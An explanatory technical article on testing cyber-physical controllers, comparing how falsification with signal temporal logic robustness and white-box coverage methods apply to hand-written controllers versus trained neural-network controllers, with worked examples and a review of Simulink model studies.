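# Do test methods built for logic-driven controllers work on neural-network controllers?

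## Closed-loop control and how controllers are tested

A controller is the part of a machine that computes, many times a second, what the machine should do next, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. Control engineers use the word "plant" for the thing it acts on, such as a car, a chemical reactor or an aircraft, and also for the simulation model that replaces that thing during testing. Most controllers consist of formulas and rules written by engineers, but practitioners have more recently begun to use trained neural networks instead. Methods for testing controllers were developed for those written by engineers, and Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* that it was unclear how well these methods work on neural networks.

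Adaptive cruise control is a convenient running example. Song and colleagues use a model of it released by MathWorks, the company behind the engineering software MATLAB. In the model, one car drives behind another. The driver of the rear car, which the literature calls the ego car, sets a cruising speed, and the system should hold that speed as long as the gap to the lead car stays larger than a safe distance. When the gap gets too small, the ego car should drop back and follow. The plant is the motion of the two cars. The controller receives measurements such as the speeds and the gap, and returns an acceleration for the ego car. The lead car's acceleration comes from outside the system and is the only thing a tester can vary.

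Connecting controller and plant gives a closed loop, in which each control action changes the controller's next input. Suppose the controller brakes slightly late. The gap is smaller at the next step, so the controller brakes harder, the ego car slows more than it needed to, and the gap opens up again. Whether the cars collide depends on this whole sequence, so it can't be determined from the controller's responses to isolated situations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) draws the same conclusion for any system in which software and physical machinery interact: testers have to run the two together, and the space of possible failures is enormous because a failure is a trajectory over time.

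### Four ways to compute an action

The literature usually calls hand-written controllers "traditional". "Logic-driven" is more descriptive, since what they have in common is explicit control laws, branches and limits. The simplest is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It works from the error $e$, the difference between where the plant is and where it ought to be, and adds up three quantities, each multiplied by a fixed gain:

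$$u(t) = K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_D\, \frac{de}{dt}(t)$$

The terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how the error is changing. For cruise control, $e$ could be the gap minus the safe distance. If the gap is 4 metres too short and shrinking by 2 metres per second, gains of $K_P = 0.2$ and $K_D = 0.5$ give $-0.8 - 1.0 = -1.8$ metres per second squared (leaving the integral term aside), which is moderate braking. An engineer can see from these terms how much of the braking came from the gap being too short and how much from it shrinking.

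Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the fixed formula with a small optimisation problem. At every step, the controller uses a simplified model of the plant to predict the next few seconds. It then searches for the sequence of accelerations that brings the ego car closest to its set speed without breaching the safe distance. It applies only the first acceleration, then starts again at the next step with fresh measurements. The MathWorks cruise controller uses MPC with a linear model of both cars' motion.

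Many controllers also switch between several control laws. A state machine keeps track of the current mode, and a condition on the measurements triggers each change. In cruise control the rule might be "if the gap exceeds the safe distance, regulate speed; otherwise regulate the gap". *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition between testing tools, lists several such controllers among the benchmarks. One picks a gear from 1 to 4 for an automatic transmission. Another runs an F-16's ground-collision avoidance as a finite-state machine. A fuel controller has a normal mode, which corrects measured errors, and a power mode, which computes its command without waiting for an error to appear. The benchmark's requirements set the boundary between the two modes at a throttle angle of 61.2 degrees, so a tiny change in the throttle can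 switch the control law.

A neural controller has no such line written into it. The network takes in a list of numbers (speeds, the gap, perhaps recent errors) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer outputs the acceleration. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), a training algorithm sets the weights by trial and error. It runs many simulated drives, scores each step with a reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions with a higher total reward become more likely. The reward that Song and colleagues used for cruise control penalised breaches of the safe distance and increased as the ego car came closer to its target speed. Training produces a function from observations to actions, called a policy. The finished network need not contain any branch or limit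 that corresponds to the safe distance, even though the reward depended on it.

### Requirements and the robustness value

Testing needs a precise statement of what counts as failure, and "drives safely" is not one. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals, meaning quantities that vary over time. Two requirements for the cruise controller, both from Song and colleagues, show the main operators:

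$$\Box_{[0,50]}\,(d_{rel} \geq d_{safe}) \qquad\qquad \Diamond_{[0,50]}\,(v_{ego} \geq 1)$$

The box means "always" and the diamond "eventually", each over the interval in the subscript. The box formula requires the gap $d_{rel}$ to be at least the safe distance throughout a 50-second drive, and the diamond formula requires the ego car's speed to reach at least 1 at some moment of the drive. The speed requirement rules out a controller that never moves the car, which would satisfy the gap requirement quite well. Operators can also be nested, as when Song and colleagues require that whenever the gap falls below the safe distance plus 0.2, it must be back above that threshold within one second.

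A plain yes or no would say whether a drive broke the rule, but it could not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass, and a search for failures needs exactly that information. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, set out the number that most of this literature relies on, reformulating an earlier measure by Fainekos and Pappas. For a basic condition of the form $f(x) \geq 0$, the robustness value $\rho$ is just $f(x)$. Putting "not" in front of a formula flips the sign, and joining two formulas with "and" takes the smaller of the two values. "Eventually" takes the largest value over its interval, since one good moment is enough. "Always" is the same as "not eventually not", and working through the two sign changes turns the maximum into a minimum:

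$$\rho(\Box_I\,\varphi, t) = \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t') \qquad\qquad \rho(\Diamond_I\,\varphi, t) = \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

A negative value means that the run violated the requirement. Zero counts as satisfied under Donzé and Maler's convention.

Here is a drive with five samples of the gap, and a safe distance fixed at 30 metres to keep the arithmetic short.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
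|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 42 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| Gap − 30 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Gap − 40 | 2 | −4 | −9 | −7 | −2 |

For "the gap is always at least 30", the robustness value is the minimum of the third row, which is 1, so the drive passes narrowly. For "the gap is eventually at least 40", it is the maximum of the bottom row, which is 2, and the drive passes only because of its opening moment. If the lead car had braked harder and the gap at two seconds had been 28 metres, the "always" score would have been −2, a violation by two metres. Donzé and Maler also state a guarantee based on the score. With a score of 1, any other drive whose gap differs from this one's by less than one metre at every sample is guaranteed the same verdict.

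The score loses a lot of information because a minimum uses only one of the five samples. Donzé and Maler show the same weakness for "eventually", where a signal that meets the condition for most of the interval can score the same as one that meets it only in a brief spike. They proposed a separate measure of robustness in time for this reason.

Mixed units cause another difficulty. One transmission requirement in the competition is that if engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, car speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A run satisfies this if the engine exceeds its limit or the car stays under its own, so the score is the larger of the two margins. If the engine peaks at 3,500, its margin is 500, while the car's margin can never exceed 35. The car's speed therefore doesn't affect the score until the engine's peak falls almost to its limit. Khandait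 and colleagues call this the scale problem, and one of the competing tools, ForeSee, exists largely to get around it.

### The falsification loop

Falsification is the search for an input that makes the closed loop violate its requirement. With a robustness value, this becomes a minimisation problem. The goal is to find the input with the lowest robustness value, and the search stops as soon as the value drops below zero.

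1. Describe the lead car's acceleration by a short list of numbers, for example ten values, each held for five seconds.
2. Simulate the closed loop for 50 seconds with that input and record the gap and the speeds.
3. Compute the robustness value of the recording.
4. If the value is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample. If the simulation budget has run out, stop without one.
5. Otherwise hand the scores so far to an optimisation algorithm, which proposes the next ten numbers, and go back to step 2.

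There are infinitely many ways to drive the lead car, and the list of numbers (usually called control points) restricts the search to a manageable family of them. If the lead car can change its acceleration only every five seconds, it can't brake for just one second, so the search will miss any failure that requires it to. Adding control points allows shorter braking but enlarges the space to search. In the 2019 edition of the competition, one team described the transmission's inputs with seven throttle points and three brake points, and went down to four and two for some requirements to keep the space small (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, 2019). The same team used 126 points for a wind turbine.

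The crudest method for step 5 is random sampling, which draws every input afresh and ignores the scores. This is fine when failures are common. If the failing inputs fill 1% of the search space, 300 independent uniform draws miss all of them about 5% of the time. If they fill 0.1%, the draws miss them about 74% of the time, and a search that learns from its scores can help. Nelder-Mead keeps a small cluster of inputs (a triangle, if there are two numbers to choose) and repeatedly replaces the worst one, typically by reflecting it through the others. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the inputs that scored lowest. Simulated annealing takes random steps from its current input, accepting every step that lowers the score and some that raise it, so that it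 can escape a local minimum. In the form that Corso and colleagues give, it accepts a step that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$; with $\beta = 1$, that is about 14% for an increase of 2. Bayesian optimisation fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the most promising input to simulate next, which is useful when each simulation is slow.

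Working tools combine these methods. In the custom set-up for the 2019 competition that Ernst and colleagues describe, Breach first tries up to 64 inputs whose control points are all at their extreme values, brings the total to 100 with evenly scattered inputs, and then runs Nelder-Mead from the best of them. If Breach consistently finds a violation in fewer than 100 simulations with this set-up, the optimiser never ran, and the problem was probably easy.

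Nearly all of these algorithms involve chance, so a single search is weak evidence. Researchers therefore repeat the search and report the falsification rate, which is the share of attempts that find a violation within the budget. Song and colleagues made 30 attempts per controller, with a budget of 300 simulations each. The competition used 50 attempts of 300 simulations in 2019 and 10 attempts of 1,500 in 2026. Both competition reports also give the average number of simulations needed, but they average only over successful attempts, so a tool that succeeds once, by luck, on its fifth simulation looks very fast. A rate of zero is harder to interpret than a high one, because either the search missed the failures or there were none within its reach.

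Breach and S-TaLiRo are the two tools discussed most often below. Both are MATLAB add-ons that test models built in Simulink, MATLAB's block-diagram environment, which is widely used in industry. *BreachFlows* (Donzé, 2020) reports that Breach is used in industry, particularly by carmakers. S-TaLiRo (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) connects a sampler, a simulator and a robustness calculator in a loop. If the search runs out of time, the tool returns the lowest-scoring run it found, which may still help an engineer see where the design is weak. S-TaLiRo now has a Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo. In *PSY-TaLiRo*, Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021) connected it to a simulated drone running the PX4 autopilot and tested, among other things, whether the drone kept out of exclusion zones.

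In principle, steps 1 to 5 use only the input and the recorded output, which is what testers mean by black-box testing. Grey-box methods also use some knowledge of the controller's internals, and code coverage and fault localisation, two other standard ways of testing software, work on the internals. Thibeault and colleagues write that their most general interface "makes no assumptions about the underlying architecture" of the system behind it. An engineer could replace the MPC cruise controller with a trained network and run the same search without changing the tool's code. The search might not find failures as reliably, though, because the optimiser chooses its next input from the scores, and the scores depend on how the particular controller responds to inputs in its loop. The question is which of the five steps, if any, depends on what is inside the controller.

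## What the testing methods assume about a controller

None of the five steps of the falsification loop requires examining the controller's internals, so in principle none depends on whether an engineer wrote the controller or a training algorithm produced it. *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes white-box testing, which does use the internals, specifically the conditions in the program's code. The theoretical case that methods built for logic-driven controllers fail on neural networks is strong for white-box methods and much weaker for falsification, which is usually black-box.

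### Methods that read the controller

A white-box testing tool runs the program once and collects the condition at every branch it reaches. It then negates one of those conditions and solves for an input that satisfies the new set, so that the next run takes a different path. Suppose a rule-based cruise controller regulates speed when the gap exceeds the safety distance, and the first run has a gap of 40 metres and a safe distance of 30. Negating that condition and solving might give a gap of 29 metres. The next run would then use the other control law, so two tests would cover both modes.

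Testing a program path by path works well if there are few enough paths and if the program behaves similarly on all inputs that take the same path, so that a few tests can represent them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If the input is a 32-bit number, a random test has one chance in about 4.3 billion of using that number. But the program has to compare its input with that number somewhere, and a tool that can read the comparison can solve for the input that triggers the misbehavior.

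A neural network contains no such comparison. Its developers influence its rules only indirectly, through the training data and its architecture. The network's code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a branch-based method has almost no conditions to negate. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code.

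White-box methods also rely on a link between requirements and pieces of logic. NASA's software engineering handbook requires 100% modified condition/decision coverage for safety-critical software, so tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This rule makes sense if the safety-relevant decisions are in the conditions. Cofer (2023) argued in conference slides that a network lacks the link between requirements and logic, because its neurons, weights and lines of code don't represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements.

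*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) gives the example of an electric motor. Its traditional controller keeps the current within limits with saturation blocks, which cut a signal off at a fixed maximum and minimum. Replacing the control law with a learned policy removes that explicit structure. Designers of learned controllers typically handle limits during training instead, through penalties in the reward or the design of the training environment. An inspector can check the setting of a saturation block, but the trained network has no corresponding part to check. Yusuf and Gaaloul call this "breaking traceability". An engineer could make the current limit traceable again by putting a saturation block after the network, but the network's choices within that limit would still not be traceable.

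However, white-box methods had trouble with controllers even before neural networks were used. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that branch and line coverage don't capture continuous states such as speed and distance. A cruise controller could pass through both of its modes in the first ten seconds of an uneventful drive, which would complete branch coverage without testing what happens when the lead car brakes hard.

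### Methods that only run it

The argument for expecting falsification to transfer to neural-network controllers is that it only needs the controller to run in the simulator. Sheikhi and colleagues likewise treat both the control software and the physics simulator as black boxes.

Song and colleagues doubted that this is enough. They wrote that falsification methods are "guided by logic semantics", so it was unclear whether they work on AI controllers, which are statistical and hard to interpret. This reasoning mixes two senses of "logic". Falsification is guided by signal temporal logic, the language of the requirement, whereas a network lacks control logic, meaning the branches, modes and limits of a hand-written controller. The robustness value depends only on the requirement and the recorded drive, so the same recording gets the same score whether a PID controller, an MPC controller or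 a network was driving.

Falsification research developed around systems with explicit switching. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) defines hybrid systems as physical systems with continuous dynamics combined with digital controllers "that are inherently discrete". Some falsification methods need the switching structure. The algorithm in *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) takes the system as a hybrid automaton, which is a list of named locations, each with its own affine equations of motion (linear plus a constant), and conditions called guards for moving between them. It searches among trajectories that visit the same sequence of locations for the one with the lowest robustness value. A tester can't run it on a controller that is only available as a black box. The search loop used by Breach and S-TaLiRo,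 however, does not depend on the controller's form.

The optimiser works only from scores, but the controller affects how the score changes as the input changes. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) calls robustness only a heuristic for finding violations, since a search that always moves to a lower score can end up in a local minimum. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no search algorithm beats all others when performance is averaged over all possible functions. If researchers chose and tuned their searches on scores from logic-driven controllers, the same searches could do worse on scores from networks. The theorem doesn't predict that they will, because it averages over all possible functions, including a vast number that no car or reactor could generate.

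### Few named regions or many unnamed ones

It is tempting to describe the difference between the two kinds of controller as piecewise rules against a smooth network. That description is wrong for a large class of networks. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: $\max(0, z)$. A network of ReLU neurons is a piecewise linear function. (Strictly, the pieces are affine, but the literature mostly calls them linear regions.)

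A simple PID controller shows how close the two can be. Drop the integral term and limit the acceleration command $u = K_P e + K_D \dot e$ to between −3 and 2 metres per second squared. The controller now has three regions: full braking, the linear law, and full acceleration. Two ReLU neurons, with the error and its rate of change as inputs, compute exactly the same thing:

$$-3 + \max(0,\, u + 3) - \max(0,\, u - 2)$$

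For $u = -5$, both maxima are zero, so the output is −3. For $u = -1.8$, the moderate braking of the earlier example, the output is −3 + 1.2 = −1.8. For $u = 4$, the output is −3 + 7 − 2 = 2.

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller normally solves an optimisation problem at every step. If the prediction model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, engineers can instead compute the solution for all states in advance, a technique called explicit MPC. *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control* (2020) describes the result as a piecewise affine map from state to action. The map divides the states into flat-sided regions, each with its own affine formula. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a deep ReLU network of a predetermined size can represent any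 such control law exactly.

Suppose an engineer has one explicit MPC law as both a table of regions with a lookup routine and an equivalent ReLU network. Given the same random seed, and ignoring rounding, a black-box search would try the same inputs on both and find the same violations after the same number of tests. A tool that reads branches would get very different results on the two, because the network evaluates its layers without determining which region the state is in. The controller's form in itself therefore can't affect black-box falsification, but the function it computes can, and training may well produce a different function. A network trained by reinforcement learning doesn't imitate MPC at all, and even one trained to imitate MPC usually only approximates it, which is why *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) investigates whether the approximation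 is close enough to keep the closed loop stable.

The number of regions does differ a lot between a network and a typical state machine. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) notes that each hidden ReLU neuron has two modes, zero and non-zero. With two inputs, the boundary between those modes is a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. With no lines there is one region. A new line that crosses all $m$ existing lines at separate points is cut into $m + 1$ segments, and each segment splits a region in two, so the new line adds $m + 1$ regions. Fifty neurons in one hidden layer therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general maximum for $n$ neurons in one hidden layer and $d$ inputs:

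$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

With a single input, the sum is $n + 1$, or 51 regions for 50 neurons. For the same 50 neurons with five inputs, a modest number for a controller, it is about 2.4 million, compared with four gears in the automatic transmission used in the yearly competition.

These are upper limits, and the actual number of regions is hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting them is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes an efficient algorithm very unlikely. A tester who wanted to run one test per region would therefore struggle to work out how many tests were needed.

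Trained controllers seem to have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum for deep networks, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons, to move four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a swimmer. They counted how many region boundaries each controller crossed as the body moved. The density of boundaries was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and slightly higher in deeper networks. For the running body reported in most detail, training raised the number of crossings along the final controller's path by only about 50%.

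Cohan and colleagues found that regions were about as dense along the controller's own paths as along the paths of bodies that took random actions. They had thought regions might become denser where the controller spends its time, giving it finer control there. The result is some evidence against the regions being learned equivalents of modes, which should cluster around situations that matter for the task. The evidence comes mainly from cyclic movements such as running, although density also increased only gradually during training on a simulated lunar landing.

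It is more useful to distinguish controllers with a few named regions from those with very many unnamed ones. An engineer chose the region "third gear" for a reason, and can discuss it in a review and test it separately. Region 817 of a network also has a formula, but nobody chose it, and its borders needn't match the safe distance or anything else in the requirements. MPC resembles a network in this respect, even though the literature counts it as traditional. The regions of explicit MPC follow from an optimisation problem, and *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* warns that storing them all can take excessive memory.

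Numbers like these matter for methods that need the switching structure. The 2011 descent algorithm, for example, compares trajectories that share a sequence of locations. In principle, it could be applied to a ReLU network connected to a plant with affine dynamics, written as a hybrid automaton with one location per region. But if a drive crosses hundreds of regions, a slight change in the input will often change the sequence, which leaves the algorithm little room to improve a trajectory within any one sequence.

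A network whose neurons use the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, computes a smooth function, with no corners. The toy example below uses tanh neurons because they differ most from a hard threshold.

### What a search has to work with

Take a toy fuel controller with one input $x$, the throttle opening in per cent, held constant during a run. The controller returns a number $u$ between −1 (full correction of the fuel mixture) and 1 (no correction). The mixture then deviates from its target by $3.5 + 2.5u$ per cent, and the requirement allows at most 5. The robustness value is the difference:

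$$\rho = 5 - (3.5 + 2.5u) = 1.5 - 2.5u$$

A threshold controller applies full correction below an opening of 90 and none at 90 or above. A single-neuron tanh controller computes $u = \tanh((x - 69)/30)$. Both violate the requirement on roughly the top tenth of the range.

| Throttle opening | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, threshold controller | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
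| ρ, tanh controller | 3.95 | 3.82 | 3.37 | 2.23 | 0.62 | −0.01 | −0.44 |

Suppose a simple search starts at 40, tests the points 10 to either side, and moves to whichever scores lower. On the tanh controller, it moves to 50, then 60, and so on until it finds a violation at 90 on its seventh simulation. On the threshold controller, 30, 40 and 50 all score 4.00, so the search can only guess at random, with a one in ten chance of finding a violation on each draw. In this example, the network is easier to falsify because its scores keep falling between 40 and the violation at 90.

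Now suppose that training produced a slightly larger network, with three tanh neurons:

$$u = 0.6\tanh\!\left(\frac{x-69}{30}\right) + 0.75\,\big[\tanh(5(x-22)) - \tanh(5(x-23))\big]$$

The first term is a weaker version of the old curve and no longer reaches the failure threshold. The bracket is almost zero except between about 22 and 23, where it raises $u$ sharply.

| Throttle opening | 0 | 20 | 22.5 | 24 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
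|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, three-neuron controller | 2.97 | 2.89 | −0.83 | 2.86 | 2.62 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

The network now fails only between about 22.1 and 22.9, which is less than 1% of the range. The same search, again starting at 40, follows the slope up to 100, where the score is 0.34, and stops without finding a violation. The slope helped the search before, but now it leads away from the failure. Random guessing needs ten draws on average to find the threshold controller's failure and about 130 to find this one, so the threshold controller's failure is now easier to find.

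Hand-written code can also have needles like this, as the 0xdeadbeef example shows, but a tester can look for a suspicious comparison in the code. In a network with three neurons, a tester can still find the dip by inspecting the weights, since $5(x - 22)$ changes sign at 22. In a network with hundreds of neurons and several layers, each output depends on too many weights at once for inspection to work, so testers need an automatic way to use the weights.

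In a real closed loop, the two types of controller are harder to tell apart. A cruise controller may switch modes at a fixed gap, but as the lead car brakes harder, the switch happens earlier and the smallest gap shrinks gradually, so the robustness value needn't be flat. A neural network may give a bad command for only a fraction of a second, and the car's inertia may keep it from having much effect. The command may also carry the car into a state that the network handles even worse. Knowing the type of controller isn't enough to predict which of these will happen.

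### Which searches assume continuity

Search algorithms differ in how regular they require the scores to be. According to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), Bayesian optimisation and the methods that search without fitting a model all assume that the inputs are continuous quantities within fixed bounds. This assumption is about inputs such as the lead car's acceleration or the throttle, so it holds equally well for either kind of controller, but it doesn't settle whether the score is continuous.

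| Search | What it uses | Does it assume a continuous score? | On a flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing | No | Unaffected |
| Simulated annealing | Differences between scores | No | Accepts every step and wanders |
| CMA-ES | The ranking of a batch | No | Has only ties to rank, and drifts |
| Nelder-Mead | The ranking of a small cluster | Not formally, but its moves rely on nearby inputs scoring alike | Shrinks to a point |
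| Bayesian optimisation | The scores themselves, fitted to a model | Yes, in its usual form | Spreads out to where it has few samples |
| Gradient descent | The slope at a point | Yes, and it needs the slope to exist | Stays where it is |

In *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) use gradient descent to lower the robustness value locally and simulated annealing to search more widely, although they acknowledge that the problem is usually neither convex nor smooth. *D4+* (2025), a work on dangerous driving manoeuvres, therefore goes too far in ruling out gradient descent for robustness values on the grounds that no gradient is available. A differentiable network provides gradients that a hard threshold doesn't, so a gradient-based search can benefit more from a neural controller than from a state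 machine.

If anything, the continuity assumption fits neural networks better than it fits the mode-switching controllers on which the field developed its methods, because the output of a feed-forward network with ReLU or tanh neurons never jumps. But the dip in the toy example is also continuous, and Bayesian optimisation would still often miss it. After scores of 2.89 at an opening of 20 and 2.86 at 24, a model that assumes gradual changes will predict about 2.87 in between, with high confidence, and the algorithm will run its simulations elsewhere. The score falls by about 9 per unit of throttle at the steepest part of the dip, but never changes by more than 0.05 on the rest of the curve. The search needs a score that changes little over the distance between two samples, and continuity doesn't guarantee that for any controller.

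## What Simulink models show about the two kinds of controller

Each block in a Simulink diagram does one small job, such as adding two signals or capping one, so researchers can count blocks to check how many real controllers contain explicit limits and branches. Yusuf and Gaaloul did this for 62 controllers from open-source repositories, MathWorks examples and competition benchmarks. Half are traditional, including four linear quadratic regulators (LQR), which multiply the measured state by fixed gains. Of the 31 "AI-enabled" controllers, 23 use deep reinforcement learning (DRL), three use other neural networks and five use fuzzy logic. Those five aren't really neural controllers, because fuzzy logic applies if-then rules by degrees, and engineers commonly write the rules themselves.

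Yusuf and Gaaloul excluded the plant's blocks, sorted the rest into ten categories, and used three measures for each category. "Coverage" is the category's share of all blocks when the models are pooled, and is unrelated to test coverage. "Mean normalized presence" is the category's share within each model, averaged over the models. "Model-level prevalence" is the percentage of models with at least one block in the category. Suppose one controller has 900 blocks, 90 of them for arithmetic, and another has 100 blocks, 50 of them for arithmetic. Coverage is then 14%, mean presence is 30% and prevalence is 100%. Large models dominate coverage, and prevalence doesn't distinguish a model with one arithmetic block from a model with fifty.

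### Limit blocks

Blocks that limit a signal, such as saturation blocks and rate limiters (which cap how fast a signal can change), appear in 32% of the traditional controllers and 13% of the AI-enabled ones. Logic and event blocks, such as comparisons and logical operators, are more common in the AI-enabled controllers (77%) than in the traditional ones (39%). The table gives Yusuf and Gaaloul's percentages for each type of controller as numbers of models.

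| Type of controller | Models | With limit blocks | With logic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LQR | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| State machine | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional logic | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| DRL | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Other neural network | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Eight of the ten traditional controllers with limit blocks are PID controllers. Only two of the 20 non-PID traditional controllers (10%) have any, slightly less than the share among AI-enabled controllers. Replacing a PID controller with a DRL network will therefore probably remove some explicit limit blocks, but an MPC controller probably has none. MPC normally treats limits as constraints in its optimisation problem, so they don't appear as blocks in the diagram. An engineer still sets them as explicit numbers, which a reviewer can trace.

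The literature on controller design shows a similar difference. Limit blocks are 6 of the 31 block types mentioned in Yusuf and Gaaloul's sources on traditional control, and none of the 28 in their sources on AI control. Because designers of learned controllers tend to handle limits during training, Yusuf and Gaaloul want modelling tools to display reward penalties and training-environment choices for reviewers to inspect. These would show what the designers tried to prevent, but a penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained network stays within the limit.

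A controller without a limit block can still have a hard limit. The cruise-control network in Song and colleagues' benchmark ends with a tanh layer and then a scaling layer, so its acceleration command stays within a fixed range whatever the weights are. The plant may also contain a saturation block that represents an actuator's physical limits, but Yusuf and Gaaloul didn't count saturation blocks there.

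Limit blocks do count when a tool measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a model. MathWorks' *Model Objects That Receive Coverage* explains that Simulink's own tool treats each output limit on a discrete-time integrator as a decision, which is true at a time step if the result goes beyond the limit and false otherwise. The tool also measures saturation blocks and rate limiters. If a saturation block keeps the cruise controller's acceleration between −3 and 2 metres per second squared, the tool can report that no test has yet made the controller command an acceleration below −3.

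The list of blocks that Simulink's coverage tool analyses has no entry for a neural network or a reinforcement-learning agent. According to MathWorks' *Model Objects That Do Not Receive Coverage*, the tool doesn't analyse decisions or conditions for unlisted blocks. Building the network out of gain blocks, which multiply a signal by a constant, wouldn't help much, because they are listed only for integer overflow. Testers who replace the PID law with a network can therefore lose the reminder to test hard braking. They could instead write the limit as a requirement, $\Box(-3 \leq u \leq 2)$, and run falsification on either controller, but somebody has to know that the limit should be there.

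### Logic blocks

Of the 24 AI-enabled controllers behind the 77% figure for logic blocks, 23 are DRL controllers, which Yusuf and Gaaloul note share a standard wrapper, whatever the plant. In every category, the DRL controllers have the same share whether one pools their blocks or averages over models, as one would expect from near-identical diagrams. For questions about structure, the 23 models are therefore closer to one observation than to 23. Only one of the other eight AI-enabled controllers has a logic block, so the 77% figure is weak evidence against the idea that neural controllers have no logic.

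Logic blocks make up 1.4% of the blocks in the DRL controllers, compared with 12.5% in the conditional-logic controllers. Yusuf and Gaaloul recorded each block's type but not what it does. For example, a comparison in the wrapper might decide when to end a training run, and a tester could exercise both of its outcomes without testing how the network responds when the lead car brakes. Blocks inside the AI component also count towards the other categories, because the component usually sits in a nested subsystem, so it's unclear how many of the logic blocks are in the wrapper and how many are in the component that runs the network.

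The logic-block category also misses a lot of branching. Only one of the three state machines is counted as having a logic block, although state machines use conditions to change mode. Yusuf and Gaaloul put If and Switch Case blocks in the same category as ports and subsystems. They also count a custom MATLAB function as user-defined code, however many if-statements it contains, and every state machine, MPC controller and DRL controller in the collection has user-defined code. White-box tools need branches to derive each new test from the last, and the prevalence of logic blocks is a poor guide to how many paths such a tool would find in either kind of controller.

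### What a reviewer can see

Most blocks in both kinds of controller are what Yusuf and Gaaloul call scaffolding, meaning ports, subsystems and related blocks. Scaffolding makes up 69% of all blocks in the traditional controllers and 72% in the AI-enabled ones. The averages per model differ more, at 55% and 74%, but the DRL wrapper strongly influences the second figure. The similarity is somewhat reassuring for a black-box tester, since the network sits inside a familiar kind of diagram, but it makes the part that matters harder for a reviewer to spot.

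Yusuf and Gaaloul showed screenshots of 12 of the models to 13 practitioners. At least 11 recognised each traditional controller, and 10 or 11 recognised each AI-enabled one except a steam condenser controller, which only five identified as AI-enabled. In that model, a neural network sits among conventional dynamics blocks and feedback loops. A tester could still use branch and limit tests on the conventional parts of such a hybrid, but would first need to know where the network begins.

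The practitioners also rated how essential each group of blocks was, from 1 to 5. Limit blocks averaged 3.1 in AI-enabled controllers and 2.5 in traditional ones, although they occur more often in traditional controllers. They were rated 3.2 in DRL controllers, although none of the 23 DRL controllers contains one. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that participants mistook other signal-shaping blocks for limits, and they warn that reviewers could make the same mistake in manual safety reviews. The evidence is weak, since the participants came from the researchers' own contacts and saw only one DRL model, but the mistake is plausible in a diagram that consists mostly of supporting blocks.

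Published proofs about controllers have a similar traceability problem. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) reviews 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. It extracts 321 guarantees, such as a claim that a system never leaves a safe set of states, and the 423 assumptions behind them. The papers rarely stated assumptions about the neural network. Most guarantees for systems with a network relied on general assumptions about the model, for example by treating the network as any other smooth function. When such a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network caused the failure, a problem the review calls an "attribution gap".

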